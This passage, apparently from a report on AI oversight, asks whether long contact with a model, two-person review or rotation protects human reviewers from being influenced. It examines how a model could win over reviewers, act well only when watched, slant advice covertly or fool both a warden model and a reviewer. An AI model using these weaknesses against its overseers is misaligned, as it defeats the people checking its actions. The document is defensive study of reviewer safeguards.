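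### Four weeks with a warm or a cold model

The most detailed evidence on attachment comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 British adults who matched the census on age, gender and race, and had them talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each participant used one of five versions, ranging from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking". The warm versions joked, expressed feelings, talked about themselves and showed an interest in the user. Another 1,506 people had only one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

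All five versions came from Llama 3.1, a model whose internal workings anyone can inspect and alter. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. The researchers used pairs of warm and cold replies to find another such list, called a steering vector, that makes the model warmer when added partway through the processing. Adding half of the vector makes the model slightly warmer, and subtracting it makes the model colder. A written instruction to be friendly would have been less reliable, because users can get a model to abandon its instructions. The steered versions hardly changed their manner when simulated users asked them to.

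On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the warm versions of the model 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth, because they had tired a little of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. Over the same weeks, participants grew sadder about the end of each week's conversations. This happened with every version, but slightly faster with the warm ones. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose the model altogether.

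People can come to enjoy a model less while growing more reluctant to lose it. Kirk and colleagues found that distress at parting rose while enjoyment fell for 23 per cent of participants, although they counted any change, however small. A company that asked its reviewers only whether they still enjoyed talking to a model could miss the ones who were becoming attached to it.

The researchers also measured attachment by what people did. At the end of the study, participants could leave at once or stay for no extra pay to say goodbye to the model, and 44 per cent stayed. The odds of staying were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long trial or the single session, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

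Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the warm and cold versions and stayed stable over the month. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that people can grow attached to a model without thinking it more useful. However, nobody compared the ratings with the quality of the model's answers, so participants could have misjudged its usefulness throughout.

One of the beliefs the trial measured did change. After four weeks, people who had used a warm version rated AI systems about 5 points higher for consciousness or feelings than people who had used a cold one. Most still thought that AI was not conscious, and a single session had no detectable effect. Because a friendly manner is poor evidence of consciousness, this shift is closer to a change in judgement than sadness at parting is. It is a weaker form of the change in Blake Lemoine, who also reached his belief over many conversations.

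Warmer versions of the model were also more sycophantic. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from about 37 per cent at the coldest setting tested to 89 per cent at the warmest, though both settings were slightly outside the range used in the trial. People may therefore have grown attached to the warm versions partly because those versions agreed with them more.

The participants were members of the public with no duty to find fault, and Llama 3.1 is much weaker than the models that reviewers now see. But when Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the typical 2025 model was already fairly close to the moderately warm setting that produced the most attachment in the trial. They also found that models had become steadily more relationship-seeking over that period.

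The trial included weekly tasks that could show whether people attached to the model are easier to persuade. In one, participants discussed moral dilemmas with the model, and in another they discussed with it giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues reserved those results for a separate paper, so their published findings show that participants became attached but not how attachment affects decisions.

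### Memory and repeated contact

The forum proposal for "model whisperers" would stop a model from remembering its reviewers. Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of memory by giving half of the participants a version that received summaries of their earlier conversations. Participants clearly noticed the memory, but it didn't change how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the model. It made the model seem slightly more like a friend (by 3 points) and AI in general seem more conscious (by 4.5 points). Even without memory, the warm versions gave people a stronger impression of being remembered than the cold versions did.

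A shorter trial supports the view that contact with a model matters more than the model's memory of the person. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group the chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations, for another it had the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and for the rest it had neither. In every group, people felt closer to the chatbot and thought it more competent as the days went on, and giving it personal information did not speed this up.

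A rise in perceived competence could affect a reviewer's work more directly than closeness could, because people have less reason to check a colleague they think is competent. But a reviewer can often check a model's claims against a log, whereas advice about a strained friendship is hard to judge. It is also unclear whether the rise would continue, because participants in the British trial, which lasted almost six times as long, did not find the model more helpful as the weeks passed.

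After the last session, Akbulut and colleagues tested participants' judgement. The AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants believed that their bonus depended partly on submitting plausible ones. Those whose chatbot had information about them accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did, which suggests that the chatbot's memory had not made them less critical. The researchers could not measure the effect of contact itself, because everyone took the test once, after the same five days, and the study had no comparison group of newcomers.

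### Eight weeks of covert argument

If long contact with a chatbot made people steadily easier to persuade, one that argued quietly for weeks should change their views a lot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports a test of this on 3,160 registered American voters. They first spent four weeks using a purpose-built chatbot for ordinary tasks, long enough for their average trust in it to rise slightly. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others kept the ordinary version, and some of that group had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

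Eight weeks of covert argument changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation changed it by 21 points. The 1-point estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero, though a fuller set of three questions showed a very small shift.

The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people assigned to it never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. When it did bring up the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

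The rarity of the covert arguments doesn't fully explain their small effect. Among people who heard at least one because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was still only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. Participants whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further. Weekly surveys also showed no clear build-up in the effect. Occasional passing remarks seem to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

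These results are compatible with those of Kirk and colleagues. Attachment can grow out of contact, whatever people talk about, and the British participants encountered the model's warm or cold manner in every conversation. An opinion on basic income is unlikely to change unless the model talks about it. Someone could therefore use a chatbot for two months and miss it when it was gone, yet hold the same political views as before.

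Reviewers need to know whether attachment to a model makes its later arguments more persuasive. The American experiment provides only weak evidence that it does. People who had trusted the chatbot before the covert phase shifted nearly three times as far as those who had not, but both shifts were tiny, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Reviewers are also less protected than these voters, who rarely met relevant claims. The model is the subject of reviewers' work, so any transcript may contain a claim that bears on its safety. A smaller test within the same project seems closer to the reviewers' position. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and secretly instructed it to present social media favourably to some of them. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open conversation about basic income, and a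 shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. So a hidden slant can have a lasting effect when a person's task directly involves the subject.

Users of the covert version rated it as more biased and more intent on persuading them, by a little over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. A difference that small shows up in a survey of thousands, but a single reviewer would probably not trust such a slight impression enough to report it.

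### Content moderators and repeated claims

Content moderators, who decide whether posts break an online platform's rules, read doubtful material all day, as AI reviewers do. Some former moderators have told reporters that they came to doubt parts of the history of the Holocaust after reading posts that denied it. Their accounts don't show how common this is, but one possible cause is the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find a claim more believable after meeting it before. The *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* combines 182 studies with 31,184 participants and puts the average effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

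Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested whether moderators' work protects them from finding claims more believable when they are repeated. During a normal shift, 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19. After some unrelated questions, they judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5 per cent of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3 per cent of the new ones, and repetition increased belief in false headlines about as much as in true ones. The effect was about the same size as among the public in the two countries.

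In a second experiment with 239 other moderators, some rated each headline's accuracy, rather than how interesting it was, when they first saw it. This removed the effect of repetition on false headlines. The group was fairly small, but the result is more credible because the same change had worked with more than 2,000 members of the public.

A reviewer may read the same sort of claim hundreds of times, such as a model's statement that it has tested its code and found no problems. A reviewer told to look for dangerous content may never ask whether that statement is true, and it could come to seem reliable through familiarity. The experiments suggest that requiring reviewers to mark such claims as supported or unsupported when they first read them could help prevent this with little effort.

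Lin and colleagues tested a single repetition within one session, so they did not measure what happens over months, although they cite earlier research in which further repetitions strengthened the effect. They also asked some moderators to consider how interesting a headline was, which may have drawn them away from their work habits. AI reviewers whose main task is to check facts may therefore already have the protection that the accuracy question provided.

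Repetition had a larger effect in these experiments than in the one on basic income, where hearing more arguments made no difference. But the moderators judged unfamiliar headlines shortly after first reading them, while the voters gave their opinion of a policy, often days or weeks after a brief remark about it. Repeated exposure may therefore affect a reviewer's belief in small factual claims more readily than their general view of whether a model is safe.

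### Prison staff and small favours

Prison officers see inmates every day and have authority over them, and inmates may gain by winning them over. Most officers keep a professional distance, but some form romantic relationships with inmates or smuggle things in for them. Worley, Tewksbury and Frantzen (2010) interviewed 32 inmates involved in improper relationships with staff, and describe some inmates as "adept at manipulating prison staff".

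Improper relationships between prison officers and inmates usually develop in steps. In disciplinary files on 508 security staff in Texas prisons from 1995 to 1998, the process took weeks or months. An officer needs inmates' cooperation to keep a wing calm, so overlooking a minor breach of the rules can be sensible. But a small favour may lead to a friendship, or give the inmate something to report if the officer refuses a larger one.

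Even without any threat, a reviewer's past leniency can give them a reason to be lenient again. Suppose they pass a doubtful transcript because the model has been reliable so far. If a worse example of the same fault appears a month later, reporting it means admitting that they let the first one through. The more such decisions they have made, the more awkward it becomes to start reporting the fault.

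Deliberate manipulation may be less common than officers' training suggests. In 25 proven cases of sexual contact between staff and offenders in the prisons and probation service of England and Wales, the files mention manipulation by the offender in only three. The files rarely include the offender's own account, so the true number could be higher. Still, many of the staff described an emotional bond, which can form without a plan on either side. A reviewer may also form a bond with a model without any deliberate manipulation.

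In Texas, most violations came within an employee's first three years, which does not fit the idea that risk simply grows with time. Newcomers may not yet have learned the limits, or new staff may make up a large share of the workforce because many officers leave within a few years. The files cover only staff who were caught, so the risk for each year of service can't be calculated without knowing how many others served as long.

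Prison officers differ from AI reviewers in other ways too. They meet inmates in person, and many of the known cases involve sex. Officers who smuggle goods also know they are breaking the rules, whereas a reviewer who has become too generous to a model may be following every rule. Inspectors at banks and nuclear plants, who judge an organisation's work, are probably a closer match.

### Trust earned through useful work

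A person can also gain undeserved authority by doing good work for a long time. The best-known recent example involves xz, a free file-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin maintained it unpaid. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent him a small, harmless improvement in October 2021, and then many more.

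In 2022 other accounts, probably fake, began to complain that the project was moving too slowly and to press Collin to hand over control. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and limited time, and in June he described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already". By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the program directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release. As co-maintainer, Jia Tan did not need anyone's approval to add code (The Intercept, 2024), and in February 2024 they added a hidden way into other people's computers. Andres Freund, an engineer who did not work on xz, discovered it about five weeks later.

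Collin had good evidence that Jia Tan was a capable programmer, but he could infer almost nothing from it about Jia Tan's intentions. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 volunteers is an impostor and that impostors do sound work until they attack. After 500 sound contributions, the chance that a given volunteer is an impostor is still 1 in 1,000, because an honest volunteer and an impostor would have produced the same record.

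A model might behave well only when its work is likely to be checked. A reviewer who has read a thousand sound transcripts from such a model has learned a good deal about its ordinary work under review, but much less about what it would do if it could gain by misbehaving and nobody was looking. The reviewer could reasonably spend less time on routine cases, but this record would not justify approving an unusual, high-stakes action with less care.

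The xz attack is a single case, and long acquaintance was only one of its causes. Collin was also overworked, had little help, and faced pressure from accounts that may have been fake. An AI company can give its reviewers colleagues and time. Most volunteers who earn trust over several years presumably deserve it, so a project that never relied on anyone would lose a lot of honest work.

### An experiment with reviewers

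A company could test whether long contact with a model changes reviewers' judgement by randomly dividing new reviewers into two groups. One group would review that model for eight weeks. The other would spend the same hours reviewing a different model and start reviewing the first one only in the last few days. Both groups would have equal practice and similar fatigue, so a difference in their judgement would be more likely to come from contact with the first model.

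At the end, everyone would judge the same planted cases, some dangerous and some safe, mixed unmarked into their normal work. The company would need to count errors on both kinds, because a reviewer who has become more lenient may miss as many dangerous cases as one who has stopped paying attention.

| Reviewers with long contact, compared with the others | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Pass more dangerous cases and reject fewer sound ones | They have become lenient towards the model |
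| Pass more dangerous cases and reject more sound ones | They are checking less carefully |
| Pass fewer dangerous cases and reject fewer sound ones | They have learned how the model behaves |
| Make the same errors but feel more attached | Attachment has not yet affected their judgement |

After the test, reviewers would answer the questions that Kirk and colleagues used to measure attachment, since asking beforehand might prompt them to correct for their feelings. The company could also use a steering vector to give half of each group a warm version of the model and the other half a cold one. If long contact increased errors only with the warm version, rapport would be the likely cause. If it increased errors equally with both, familiarity would be a better explanation, and making the model less friendly would not help.

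If reviewers with short contact pass 20 per cent of dangerous cases and those with long contact pass 30 per cent, such a study would need about 85 reviewers, each judging 20 dangerous cases, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that some reviewers are moderately stricter than others. Detecting a rise from 20 to 25 per cent would take about 320 reviewers, and comparing warm and cold versions would take more. The hypothetical company with 25 reviewers could not run such a study alone, but a company with as many contractors as Anthropic could.

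## Whether a second reviewer resists influence better than one

Under a two-person rule, a model that has won over one reviewer, whether in an hour or over several months, still has to get past a second. The rule works only if the model rarely misleads both reviewers about the same case, which depends on how the company organises their work.

### Two signatures and separate jobs

A two-person rule for reviewers needs both people to be competent to judge the whole case. If a case involves chemistry and software, and each reviewer knows only one of them, each has to trust the other on the other subject. Both must also see the evidence themselves, since someone who reads only a colleague's summary can only judge whether to trust the colleague. And both must be able to refuse without having to persuade the other, or the more confident of the two will make the decision.

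Separation of duties gives people different jobs instead of having two people make the same decision, and the person who talks to the model cannot grant it anything. At an AI company, one employee could question the model and write up its answers, a second could judge the case from the records, a third could control the model's permissions, and an auditor could check who had changed them. If the model's answers swayed the questioner, the report would be favorable, but the model would still need the help of someone who had never talked to it to get wider access.

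Having a separate judge works well against direct requests, but less well against a mistaken verdict, because the tester's report can pass the model's influence on to the judge. Suppose the model misleads the tester in 10 per cent of bad cases (those a reviewer should reject). If the judge accepts nine out of ten of the tester's conclusions without looking further, at least 9 per cent of bad cases will get through. If the judge studies the records independently and also errs 10 per cent of the time, only 1 per cent will.

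*Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions*, the forum proposal for "model whisperers", assumes that influence does not spread between people, but it notes a possible exception for information that someone would feel compelled to share as widely as possible. A tester who believes the model is suffering might feel this way. Blake Lemoine failed to win over his colleagues, but a company that relies on keeping jobs separate should still expect an influenced tester to try to persuade others.

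### How related errors weaken a pair

Two reviewers who each err on 10 per cent of bad cases both err on only 1 per cent if their errors are unrelated, but real reviewers' errors are likely to be related. The correlation *r* measures how strongly, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for two people who always go wrong on the same cases. If each reviewer errs with probability *p*, the chance that both do is

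*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

When *p* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5 per cent. Once one reviewer has wrongly approved a case, the chance that the other will do the same is therefore 55 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

Having a colleague may also make each reviewer less careful. The last column of the table shows the result if this happens and each errs on 20 per cent of bad cases. All the figures are illustrative.

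| Correlation between errors | Both err, if each errs 10% of the time | Both err, if each errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 12% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 16% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% |

When the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the relaxed pair passes 12 per cent of bad cases, compared with 10 per cent for one careful reviewer. A relaxed pair with unrelated errors would pass only 4 per cent, so carelessness alone does not make the pair worse than the careful reviewer. The pair becomes worse once the correlation exceeds about 0.38.

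A model that addresses both reviewers makes their errors more correlated, even if they never meet, because they both read the same text. Suppose it writes a persuasive but misleading explanation for one bad case in ten. That explanation fools 80 per cent of reviewers, while the other bad cases fool only 2 per cent. Each reviewer then errs on just under 10 per cent of bad cases, but both err on 6.4 per cent, a correlation of about 0.6.

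A pair also rejects more sound work than one reviewer if either person can block a case. If each wrongly rejects 10 per cent of sound cases, the pair rejects 19 per cent when their errors are unrelated and 14.5 per cent when the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Because more independent reviewers hold up good work more often, managers in a hurry may be tempted to encourage agreement.

### Crews and guards

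Research on flight automation suggests that a second person can add very little. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They flew a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid alerted them to events that needed a response, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

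On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. If two people had checked independently and followed a wrong instruction only when both were fooled, they would have followed fewer than two of the six.

In these pairs, only the "pilot" could press the buttons, and the "co-pilot" had to solve multiplication problems as well as watch the instruments. The co-pilot could speak up but could not block anything. Many workplaces likewise give the second checker a separate workload and no veto. The result is therefore stronger evidence against adding a second checker of this kind than against a true two-person rule. The sample was also small enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit.

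Training had more effect than a colleague did. Students who learned about these two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training. Telling students they must check every instruction did not significantly reduce errors, nor did displaying "Verify" beside each one. None of the training helped them notice events the aid had missed. A reviewer who knows about automation bias may therefore question a model's false claim but still overlook something the model leaves out.

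In a related NASA study, professional pilots in two-person crews made the same kinds of error, which makes it harder to attribute the students' results to inexperience. However, the study had no pilots working alone for comparison.

Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), on nuclear security after the attacks of September 2001, warned that adding guards could make a site less safe. More guards mean more chances of hiring one who works for the attackers, and that one person may be able to defeat all the others. Guards may also put in less effort because they expect somebody else to act, which psychologists call social loafing or shirking. And people who feel safer may take greater risks. Ghaffarzadegan later built these reasons into a simulation in *How a System Backfires*.

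All these problems have counterparts at an AI company. The closest counterpart to a treacherous guard is a reviewer who is won over by the model and then persuades a colleague. The greater risks might come from managers, who could give a model wider access because two people now check its work.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had shown shirking was possible but not how strong it was. In Sagan's example, one guard alone is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried two other versions, in which each extra guard cuts the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent or 5 per cent of its current level. If the site is safe whenever at least one guard does the job, the three versions give the following results.

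| Number of guards | Sagan's example | Each extra guard cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each extra guard cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even in Sagan's example, a second guard helps. The serious losses begin with the fourth, so shirking is a better argument against large review panels than against pairs. But the table assumes that the guards' failures are unrelated, and the failures of reviewers who read the same persuasive text would be related.

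Bunn found no public data that could show which version was right, and suggested measuring guards' performance in mock attacks. He also pointed out that a larger force can keep two people present at critical tasks, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. But sites that expand quickly may have to lower their hiring standards or make existing guards work longer hours. An AI company that suddenly doubled its number of reviewers could have the same problems.

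Accounts of real failures are vivid but hard to interpret. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed that year, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. Norman suspects they missed the fault partly because there were so many of them, but a smaller group might have missed it too.

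Whether people become less careful probably depends on what they know about their backup. In a routine error-checking task, Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, found that a backup could strengthen or weaken people's sense of accountability, depending on the backup's status. Greater accountability made people more accurate and kept them working longer. A company could therefore record each reviewer's verdict under their own name, so that a careless approval can be traced to the person who gave it.

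### Discussion and the lone refusal

Many organisations use a two-person rule, or "four-eyes principle", to prevent corruption. Economists have tested it with bribery games, in which participants earn money by making deals that harm other people. Their results differ, apparently because some experimenters let the two people talk to each other.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, ran a game with 192 participants in Munich. A briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could then spend 4 units on a favour that gave the briber 16 and took 24 from the public. Other participants or a donation to Doctors without Borders represented the public. The same people played together for ten rounds, so officials who returned favours could expect more bribes.

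Officials who decided alone completed 25 per cent of the possible corrupt deals. Pairs completed 47 per cent when each official received the full bribe and 42 per cent when they shared it, although either official could block a deal by continuing to refuse. The two first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute.

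Most officials who refused at first gave way. When a pair began by disagreeing, the deal still went through 73 per cent of the time if the pair received full bribes, and 53 per cent if they split the bribe. In the pairs' messages, 56 per cent of statements were about how to earn more from the briber, and only 12 per cent mentioned the harm to others. Schikora concludes that the official with the better plan for making money usually prevailed.

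Frank, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, also found that groups behaved more corruptly than individuals in both China and Germany, whether offering or receiving bribes. The exception was German women, who behaved less corruptly in groups.

These experiments let group members talk. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, noticed that an experiment that found a benefit from the four-eyes principle had not allowed communication. That experiment paired the people offering bribes rather than those receiving them, and the pairs offered less only when they played repeatedly. To test whether communication explained the difference, Horten had 177 people, mostly students, play a game with two officials in which a bribe succeeded only if both officials accepted it. Some pairs could chat for 30 seconds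 before deciding.

Chatting hardly changed how often each official accepted a bribe (50 per cent of the time without it, 52 per cent with it), but the share of bribes that both accepted rose from 25 to 41 per cent. In the formula above, *p* stayed almost the same while *r* rose from about 0 to about 0.6. Because the officials' decisions matched much more often, the second official's veto lost much of its value.

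This was a student's seminar paper, and the evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests. Players received snacks instead of money, and a torn sheet of paper represented the harm to society. The statistical test also treated repeated choices by the same people as independent. Still, the result fits the pattern in the larger experiments and offers a simple explanation for it.

The officials in these games knew that the approvals they profited from harmed others, whereas a reviewer whom a model has persuaded thinks that approving the case is right. That could make discussion more dangerous, because the persuaded reviewer will present the model's arguments sincerely and with a colleague's credibility. But two honest reviewers both want the right answer, so one who has doubts has a better chance of being heard than an official who spoiled a profitable deal. None of the games can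 show which effect is larger.

Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s help explain why one objection can matter so much. Participants had to say which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. They agreed with the actors in a little over a third of these trials. When one actor gave the right answer, participants made only about a quarter as many errors. The lines were easy to judge, so most participants probably doubted the group even when they went along with it, whereas a second reviewer may have no doubts to act on in a difficult safety case.

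Asch's result gives a company a reason to hide approvals until everyone has judged the case, since seeing a colleague's approval makes refusal harder. The company might also show an earlier refusal to reviewers who join the case later. This would make them less independent, and some would reject sound work to support a colleague, but sending them the evidence before the objection would avoid most of that problem.

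### A model that advises from outside the conversation

A second reviewer can be another AI model. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues tested a "warden", a model that read a person's conversation with another model as it happened. After each message, the warden either stayed silent or privately sent the person a short warning and a suggestion for what to do. It did not see the other model's hidden reasoning, could not block or change that model's messages, and never wrote to it.

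The 120 participants, recruited online, each made four decisions with a model's help. They chose between two job candidates, decided which files a coding assistant could access, picked a business plan for a board meeting and invested in one of three funds. For two of the decisions, chosen at random, the model had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired or gaining access to the person's whole home directory. It gave honest help with the other two. Some participants had a warden for all four decisions, and the rest had none.

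The manipulative model succeeded 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent with one. Its success rate fell by 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in the file task and 38 in the business task. In the hiring task it fell by only 19 points, which could have been due to chance.

When the model was honest, the warden also made participants 8.6 percentage points less likely, on average, to reach the right decision. In the hiring task it misclassified ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the participant, and in the investment task it treated sound advice about average returns as suspicious. In the file task, this harm was smaller than it looks, because participants who refused an honest request usually offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading the one file the assistant needed.

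The value of a warden therefore depends on how common manipulation is. If all wrong decisions are equally harmful, a warden that prevents 35 bad outcomes per 100 manipulative conversations and causes 8.6 per 100 other conversations is worthwhile only if at least about one conversation in five is manipulative. Most reviewers probably see far less manipulation than that. But if wrongly approving a dangerous action is 100 times worse than wrongly refusing a harmless one, a warden is worthwhile even if only about one conversation in 400 is manipulative. This is a good reason to use wardens first for decisions that the company cannot easily reverse.

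The experiment did not show why the warden worked. Its advice may have been useful, or its presence may just have reminded people to be suspicious, as a few sentences of warning did in the experiment by Orchinik and Rand. The researchers who tested the warden also ran simulations in which models took the human role, and these suggest that the advice matters. The manipulator succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden explained its concern than when the warden could send only a fixed alert. Instructing the simulated person to be sceptical worked quite well, but several wardens worked better.

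The simulations covered 14 situations, two of which closely resemble a reviewer's job. In one, a lead researcher presses a safety reviewer to approve a model despite three unresolved findings from adversarial tests. In the other, a confined AI asks its operator for unrestricted internet access. Across all 14, wardens cut the manipulator's success rate from 34.7 to 12.3 per cent. A warden no more capable than the simulated person still cut it to 13.5 per cent, and one as capable as the manipulator cut it to 10.8 per cent. But the simulated people followed the warden's advice much more closely than the real ones did, so these figures are more useful for comparing wardens than for predicting how much one would help a human.

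An adviser outside the conversation has some advantages over a partner inside it. The model is not talking to the adviser, so it is not answering the adviser's doubts or building rapport. The adviser only has to consider whether someone is being manipulated, while a partner is usually also trying to finish the task. And a reviewer can ignore the adviser's private note without embarrassing a colleague. A person could do the adviser's job, though much more slowly. *LLM Wardens* did not compare its warden with a human partner, so it can't show that an adviser would do better than the paired conversations in the forum proposal.

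Using a model as the adviser creates a new dependence. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, and people who trust a warden may take the lack of a warning as approval. Reviewers could gradually stop looking for manipulation themselves, much as Skitka's students missed events the aid failed to flag. This may not matter over ten minutes, but it could over a year.

The warden also reads everything the other model writes. In the experiment, the manipulator had no reason to mislead the warden, and both were Gemini models from Google. A capable model that expected a warden might write messages that seemed harmless to both the warden and the reviewer. Two models from the same developer may also share blind spots, so a warden from another developer would probably be more independent. Even then, a company should measure how often the warden and the reviewer miss the same bad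 cases, because their errors can be correlated, as two people's can.

### Rules for a pair of reviewers

Reviewers should read the evidence separately, so that neither influences the other before they have formed their own views. Each should also write down a verdict and a reason before they talk. This extends Mitchell and colleagues' suggestion that a reviewer decide before seeing the model's recommendation.

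Recording the first verdict is not enough. The officials in Schikora's study also chose separately before they talked, and most of the refusals did not last. So a disagreement should go to another qualified person, who reads the evidence before seeing either verdict, rather than back to the two reviewers to talk out. They could still discuss the case afterwards and correct plain mistakes, but a refusal should stand until the new person has decided. This would slow down some good work, particularly if the two reviewers are as independent as they should be.

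Different backgrounds should help if they lead people to make different mistakes. The forum proposal asks for pairs who differ in gender and ethnicity as well as background, but the bribery research gives little support for choosing people by demographic group. In Frank and colleagues' experiment, all-male groups were the most corrupt in Germany, while mixed groups were the most corrupt in China. Differences in training seem more useful. A software engineer may notice that a test proves nothing, while a specialist in model behaviour may notice that the model's explanation has changed. Both still need to know enough to judge the whole case.

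The most important difference between the two reviewers may be what they read. One could see the whole transcript, including the model's explanations, while the other would see only the task, the log of the model's actions and any test results. A misleading explanation could then directly fool only the first reviewer. Of these measures, this one deals best with the errors reviewers share because they read the same text, and it doesn't require anyone to resist persuasion.

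Having the second reviewer read only logs, not the model's words, has limits. Logs can mislead if a model's actions look harmless one at a time. Some cases consist entirely of conversation, which would leave this reviewer nothing to judge. In those cases, the second reviewer could read the conversation without the model's later defence of it. Logs also take longer to understand without an explanation, and some of what the model said may be true and useful.

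The extra time is manageable if the company saves this procedure for decisions that could do serious harm. Suppose the hypothetical company with 1,200 transcripts a day sends 60 of them to a reviewer who works only from logs and spends 20 minutes on each. That takes 20 hours a day, or two and a half more people, compared with 50 if it did the same for every transcript. The company should choose the 60 by what the model could do in each case, such as deleting data or changing permissions. If it chose them by how worrying the model's summary sounded, the model could influence which of its actions got a second review.

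## Whether rotating reviewers reduces influence

Rotation guards against influence that builds up over many cases, while a second reviewer guards against influence on a single case. Rotation ends the reviewer's relationship with the system and brings in someone who has not grown used to old faults. It may also make the current reviewer more careful, because a successor will see the work. These effects need separate evidence, since a company could get some of them without rotating anyone.

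### Breaking up a bargain

Governments rotate staff to combat bribery. After the German federal government ordered rotation for sensitive posts in 1998, the economist Klaus Abbink looked for evidence that it worked, found none, and ran an experiment. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) describes a game played mostly by students in Bonn. In each of 30 rounds, a "firm" could offer an "official" up to 9 units of play money, and the experimenter tripled any bribe the official accepted. The official then chose between an honest decision and one that gave the firm 20 units more, cost the official 6 and took 3 from each of the 16 other people in the session. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3 per cent chance that both players would lose all their earnings.

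In an earlier experiment with the same game, each firm faced the same official throughout, whereas Abbink matched firms and officials at random in every round. The average bribe offer fell from 2.93 units to 1.65, and harmful decisions fell from 43.3 per cent of rounds to 14.3 per cent. Officials favoured the firm less often even when it offered a bribe, presumably because they could not expect another from the same firm.

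Later experiments broadly agree. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to reciprocating bribes. Rotation did not change the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries reciprocated bribes less often when matched with strangers. All these results come from the laboratory, and no real office could change its staff after every decision, as happened in Abbink's game.

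Little of this applies to a model that keeps no memory of its reviewers. An official in the game hopes for another bribe, and the firm keeps paying because the official delivered last time. A reviewer expects no payment, and such a model can't reward past leniency. A replacement reviewer also meets the same model, with the same manner and arguments. Rotation then limits only what has built up in the reviewer, such as attachment or a history of lenient verdicts. If a model keeps notes on its reviewers, something closer to a bargain becomes possible, but deleting the notes would be easier than rotating the reviewers.

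Rotation also does not prevent influence that takes only one conversation, and it could make matters worse by exposing more reviewers to it. With 12-week tours, more than four people a year would hold a post that one person now holds. A model that could persuade people in an afternoon would have a chance to influence each of them while they had approval power.

### A fresh eye

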